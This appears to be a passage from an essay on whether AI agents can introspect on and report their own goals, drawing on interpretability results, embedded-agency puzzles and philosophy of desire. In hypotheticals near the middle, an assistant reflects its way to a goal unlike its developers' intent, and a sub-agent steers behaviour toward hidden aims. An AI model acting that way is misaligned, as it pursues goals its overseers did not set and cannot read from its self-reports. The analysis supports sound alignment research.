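Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The *gate heads* influenced whether the model reported an injection, and one or two *router heads* influenced which word it named. When the researchers redirected the router heads to a different word, the models most often named that word. When they reset the gate heads to their state without an injection, the models tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still supplied the location. At least in this task, part of a model can have information about an internal state that doesn't appear in the model's answer.

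Zou and colleagues consider this introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. Singh and colleagues could reply that the circuit may be only a more elaborate alarm that detects a disturbance and shows where it is. This disagreement matters more for whether a model observes its own mind than for whether people can learn its goals by asking. A report that reliably changes when the goal changes is useful even if the model never represents the goal as its own.

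### Which conditions the results meet

| Result | Accuracy | Grounding | Internality | Metacognitive representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley's trained dispositions | Good for broad tendencies | Plausible, if one push causes both behaviour and description | Met | Not shown |
| Binder and colleagues' self-predictions | Moderate | Supported, because predictions followed changes in behaviour | Met | Not shown |
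| Plunkett and colleagues' preference weights | Moderate, better after training | Not established | Met | Not shown |
| Atkinson and colleagues' accurate reporters | High | Supported for the group, not for each model | Met | Not shown |
| Lindsey's injected concepts | About one trial in five | Met in successful trials | Met | Indirect evidence only |
| Zou and colleagues' injected concepts | Well above chance | Met | Met | Disputed |

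The best evidence of grounding comes from injected concepts, which are not goals. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that injections are not part of a model's normal functioning. The models that Binder and Plunkett studied, by contrast, reported on behaviour that an outsider could also observe. Atkinson and colleagues come closest to combining the two kinds of evidence, because they trace reports of preferences to what caused the choices.

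None of these experiments tested whether a model could report an instrumental goal it had picked up while learning to do something else. Make Me Say would be a good place to start. A model might learn to bring up weddings because people who talk about weddings often mention rings. The sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues published are about the target word, not about how the model tries to draw it out. Researchers could also ask the model whether it wants to talk about weddings, and why. They could then tell it that the user was certain to say "ring" anyway, and see whether it still brought up weddings.

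## Whether greater capability brings better self-understanding

Even if today's language models couldn't report an instrumental goal they had picked up in training, more capable ones might. An agent that understands the world very well should arguably understand itself too, since it is part of the world. One might also expect an able charity director to know her own motives better than an incompetent one does.

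### Why a capable agent might come to know itself

The argument has three premises:

1. A capable agent has an accurate model of the world.
2. The agent is part of the world, and its own behaviour affects how its plans turn out.
3. An agent that is wrong about itself makes mistakes that cost it success.

If all three are true, the learning that makes an agent more capable should also make its self-model more accurate.

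Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the second premise with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and affects it only through the controller, so he can work out which buttons to press without thinking about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She may change as she learns, and her plans depend on what she will do later. A woman who plans to write a novel on Sunday mornings is in Emmy's position, because her plan depends on her getting up to write.

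Working on long tasks may also lead an agent to examine its goals. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to recommend a dishwasher, and the assistant starts by removing fake reviews. When it finishes, it asks itself why it was doing that, and recalls that it wanted to compare the machines because the user had asked for a recommendation. An assistant that never asked such questions might keep sorting reviews long after it had enough. The assistant that does ask them could also ask why it does what users ask. It had treated the user's request as its final goal, and now it may find that it doesn't know what further goal the request served.

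The assistant's conclusion is hard to predict. It might decide that its goal is to be helpful in the way its developers intended, or that "helping" had only meant following the latest instruction. It might also find that it has many goals, each active in different circumstances, and try to reconcile them. To decide, it would probably imagine situations unlike any in its training, such as having no users. The goal it settles on could differ from both the one its developers intended and the one that had been guiding it.

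Competition between goals gives an agent another reason to examine them, because an instrumental goal uses time and money that other goals need. The translator wants to keep the agency happy and to learn Greek, but she can't do both on the same Friday. If she has to choose every week, she may notice that she always chooses the agency.

### How much do mistakes about oneself cost?

The third premise is the weakest. A mistake about oneself does harm only if one relies on it. The courier robot whose self-description was only "I deliver parcels" could deliver just as many as a robot with a complete description, as long as it never used that description to choose a route. Some mistakes even help. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, a person who is wrong about her motives may be more persuasive because of it.

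Now suppose the robot uses its self-model to promise delivery times. It believes it will keep going until its battery falls to 20%, but it actually turns back at 40%. After missing enough deliveries, it corrects this belief and learns to predict when it will turn back. It still doesn't know why it turns back, and it doesn't need to know why to keep its promises.

An agent's reason for acting matters when circumstances change. Suppose a robot knows only that it turns back when its battery reaches 40%. If an engineer fits a battery that cannot run flat, the robot can't tell whether it will still turn back. If it knew that it turned back only to stay charged, it could predict that it would now carry on. Knowing its goals therefore helps an agent most when it often has to plan around its own conduct in unfamiliar situations. More capable agents probably do this more often, which is the best reason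 to expect capability to improve self-understanding.

Even so, an agent that would benefit from examining its goals may not do so. *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* (2021), a reply to Alexander's essay, describes an agent that improves its own reward function, the standard by which it measures success, as it learns more about the world. According to the reply, an agent that simply learns from rewards would not naturally do this, so someone would have to design it to do so.

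### Skill and fluency without self-knowledge

People often become better at something without becoming better at describing how they do it. Most native English speakers say "a lovely old wooden table" and not "a wooden old lovely table", but few can state the rule they follow. The model that Atkinson and colleagues studied also made good choices before it could report its preferences. Its reports improved later, so self-description may sometimes develop later than skill.

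A capable agent may also divide its work among parts that have goals of their own. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world, spends much of its time making money, and creates a sub-agent that cares only about money. The sub-agent may propose plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world. They focus on the conflict between the two, but the example also shows how an agent's model of itself could omit a goal it acts on. The agent might sincerely say that it wants only to save the world while a part of it steers much of its behaviour towards profit.

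General knowledge can improve an agent's explanations of its decisions without giving it any more insight into itself. Suppose a novice doctor and an expert each explain 100 of their own decisions. A standard medical consideration caused 70 of each doctor's decisions, and something else, such as tiredness, caused the other 30. Both doctors always give a medical reason. The novice picks the right one in 40 of the 70 medical cases, and the expert in all 70. The expert's explanations are more accurate overall, but she is no better at noticing when tiredness caused a decision. Both doctors are wrong in all 30 of the other cases, and the expert's explanations are probably more convincing.

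If this is how capability improves an agent's explanations, high overall accuracy gives little reason to trust its explanation of an unusual goal. Evaluators would need to test the agent on cases where the obvious explanation is false.

### An agent cannot contain a complete model of itself

Self-understanding also has a limit that no amount of capability can remove. Demski and Garrabrant write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head". A complete model of the world would have to include every detail of the agent, so the agent's model of itself would have to be as big as the agent.

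A small example shows how much a self-model has to leave out. An agent made of 10 switches, each on or off, can be in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ states. If four of the switches serve as its self-model, they have only $2^4=16$ settings, so on average each setting has to stand for 64 states of the whole agent. For $N$ switches, of which $M$ make up the self-model, the average is

$$\frac{2^N}{2^M}=2^{N-M}$$

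Making the agent bigger doesn't improve its self-understanding. A bigger agent has room for a more detailed self-model, but it also has many more states to describe. If it has 20 switches and uses eight of them for the self-model, each setting of those eight stands for 4,096 states on average.

This limit applies to an agent's full state, not to its program. A program can refer to its own complete text by a trick called quining. The following instruction does something similar in English:

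> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole of it, including the quotation. But an agent with a copy of its own program may still not know what it will do. If it tried to find out by running a complete copy of itself, that copy would run another, and so on without end. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same kind of loop between two players who each try to simulate the other.

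An agent could still know its goals. The limit means that a self-model must leave something out, but this need not be a goal, just as a map of London can omit every lamp post and still show the river correctly. A goal like "I want to keep my position" takes up very little room in a self-model. What the self-model leaves out may depend on what the agent has needed to know about itself.

### When self-knowledge gets in the way of choosing

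So far the argument has assumed that accurate beliefs about oneself are at least harmless. A puzzle in *Embedded Agency* casts doubt on this. An agent can take a \$5 note or a \$10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. It will take the \$5 only if it can prove that this pays more. Let $P$ be the statement "If I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get nothing." The agent then goes wrong as follows:

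1. If the agent found a proof of $P$, it would take the \$5.
2. It would then get \$5, which makes the first half of $P$ true. The second half would be true as well, because in logic "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, and the agent would not take the \$10.
3. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this.
4. By a result called Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true can also prove $P$. In symbols, with $\Box$ meaning "it is provable that", $\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\rightarrow\Box P$.
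5. Given enough time, the agent proves $P$ and takes the \$5.

The agent has proved only true statements about itself, yet it still takes the smaller note. Demski and Garrabrant use the puzzle to show that we lack a good account of how an agent that can predict its own choice should reason about the choices it won't make. They don't raise it as a prediction that intelligent machines will make this mistake, and they point out that people have no trouble taking the \$10.

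A related problem is easier to recognise in people. The translator may be sure that she would leave the agency's message unanswered only in an emergency. So when she imagines not answering, she imagines an emergency, and the thought is so unpleasant that she always answers. Her prediction about herself is accurate, but because of it she never tries an ordinary delay, which might show her why she answers.

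She could make herself wait occasionally to see what happens. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a similar remedy for artificial agents, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random. They warn that acting out of character once may have different consequences from doing it regularly. For example, the agency might forgive one slow reply but not frequent ones.

### Mistaking a changing agent for a fixed one

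An agent can also misunderstand itself by assuming it stays the same. Many theories of agency describe a changing environment and an agent with a fixed policy. The usual methods for inferring goals from behaviour likewise look for one set of values that explains all of it. Suppose the father who works late did so for ten years to support his children and for another five out of habit. If he looks for a single goal behind all fifteen years, he may decide that he always loved his work, though he never did.

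People also make this mistake about the future. A man puts off his tax return because he assumes he will be just as willing to do it next month, and overlooks that each delay makes him more used to delaying. The same mistake can make people struggle against themselves needlessly. A woman who has hurt a friend may conclude that she has to control something harmful and unchangeable in herself, when she could simply act differently.

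Greater capability could make this problem worse. An agent that learns quickly, or can rewrite parts of itself, may change so fast that an accurate self-model soon becomes misleading. It would have to keep checking what its goals are.

### Owning or disowning a goal

Suppose the trustees' guarantee of another post convinces the charity director that she had been protecting her job. She can correct her self-model and do nothing else. She can also disown the goal, or endorse it and start pursuing it openly, perhaps because she decides there is nothing shameful about wanting security.

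Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of this last possibility in 1971. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to move one to act. Frankfurt imagined an addict who wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and who wishes to act on the desire to abstain. When he gives in to the craving, this unwilling addict can say that a force other than his own has moved him. A willing addict is glad that the craving moves him. A third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

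Critics ask why a second-order volition should count as what the person really wants when it is only one more desire. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, that one will need support too. Frankfurt replied that someone can commit himself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises about higher-order desires. This describes how the questions end, but a person could make such a commitment out of vanity or ignorance.

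Disowning a goal doesn't stop it from affecting behavior, whatever gives second-order volitions their authority. The unwilling addict still takes the drug. If the director tells herself that clinging to her post "isn't really me" and drops it from her self-model, she is again wrong about what drives her behavior. Her self-model needs to include both the goal and her opposition to it. A commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* imagined the robot's intelligent module recognizing both. It announces that it has no control over its body and warns anyone wearing a blue shirt to take it off or run before the body turns and fires.

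### Acting so as to make sense to oneself

The director could also change what she does to match what she believes about herself. David Velleman thinks something like this is part of all action. In his view, agents want to understand what they are doing, and this makes them favour actions they can make sense of. He imagines a man walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember why. The man stops to think, because he is reluctant to go on doing something he doesn't understand.

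On this view, an intention is a kind of belief that makes itself true. A woman on a bus expects to get off at the next stop. Given that expectation, getting off makes more sense to her than staying on, so she gets off. She knows what she will do without having to watch herself, because her expectation helps bring it about.

The same process can make more general self-descriptions come true. Suppose a message arrives from the agency while the translator is having lunch, and her desire to answer at once has a strength of 6 while her desire to finish lunch has a strength of 5. She would answer. But if she has begun to think of herself as someone who doesn't reply to clients immediately, her wish to make sense to herself might add 2 to her desire to finish lunch. She would then finish eating, and her description of herself would become a little truer. If her rent were due and her desire to answer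 were 9, she would answer anyway and have to revise the description or make an excuse.

Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that workers are still building. No map can be accurate if the workers see it and build so as to prove it wrong, but almost any map would be accurate if they followed it. In Velleman's view, people are a little like workers who try to follow the map, though some routes can't be built.

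If Velleman is right, a capable agent may come to match its self-model partly because it has become better at acting as the model describes. The match would then be evidence of the agent's present goals, but not of the goals that drove it before. It might also be superficial. Someone who wants to make sense to herself as a devoted servant of her clients will avoid openly selfish acts, but she can still act selfishly in ways she can describe as devotion.

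The wish to make sense of oneself also probably doesn't lie behind everything people do. Many people keep snacking or checking their phones without understanding why, and it bothers them very little. The wish may therefore be one motive among others, and too weak to change long-standing habits.

### Are one's real values the ones one would reach on reflection?

Some people would say that the director's real goal was never her post, whatever moved her to vote. In a comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, one reader says that if asked what he really wanted in a very strange situation, he would have some guesses but would like to defer to a smarter version of himself. He doesn't think a pattern in his behaviour gives him any reason to continue it if he decides he doesn't want to. He concludes that people get their real values from being philosophers, not from the aims one could infer from what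 they do on autopilot.

Alexander reaches a similar position in *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*. In his example, Bob thinks a homeless man who steals \$1,000 should get ten years in prison. On another occasion, he says a hedge fund manager who steals \$1,000,000 should get five. When he sees the two answers together, he will probably say that he was prejudiced and change them. An equation could predict his original answers, perhaps with terms for how hungry he was and whether his team had won, but Bob would be horrified by it and would have surgery to get rid of it. Alexander is therefore reluctant to call the equation Bob's preference. He thinks the nearest thing to a preference is a tendency in *reflective equilibrium*, meaning one that survives after a person has adjusted his tendencies and principles to fit one another.

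A commenter gave the counterexample of someone who slaps himself whenever he sees red. On reflection, he has decided that he shouldn't, but he can't remove the reflex. The tendency has survived reflection even though he doesn't prefer to slap himself. The best answer is that a tendency counts as a preference only if it survives because the person endorses it, not just because he can't remove it.

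This is a plausible account of what someone should count as her values, but not of the goals that drive her actions. The director might be right that on reflection she would value her clients above her job, but wrong about which of the two had decided her votes. Another commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* illustrated the difference by imagining a robot that says a wiser version of itself should decide what it wants, then immediately goes back to firing at blue.

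The main difficulty is that different ways of reflecting may lead to different values. Suppose the director spends a year among people who admire strong leaders and comes to think holding on to power is a worthy aim. If she had spent it with her clients, she might have concluded that she should resign. Either way, she would later say that she had finally seen what mattered. If her real values are whatever she would reach on reflection, we need to know which year counts as reflection and which as a bad influence.

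She could choose the process she trusts now, but her present attitudes are what she wanted to examine. She could ask which process her wiser self would trust, but each year would give her a different wiser self. Or she could choose the process that gives her the most information. That would correct factual mistakes, such as a false belief about what a merger would do to her clients, but two fully informed people might still care about different things. One commenter on Alexander's robot pointed out that philosophical intuitions vary far more between people than basic desires do, so this approach would probably yield very diverse values.

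Feeling settled does not show that reflection has gone well, either. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* observes that people who seek reflective equilibrium stop when they no longer feel an urge to change their views, so "the morality judges itself". Errors at the start can therefore lead them to settle on the wrong views.

An agent that overlooks one of its own goals makes an error of this kind. Before the trustees made their offer, the director believed she cared only about her clients. If she had examined her values then, she would have found no conflict among them, and her wish to keep her job would have continued to determine her votes.
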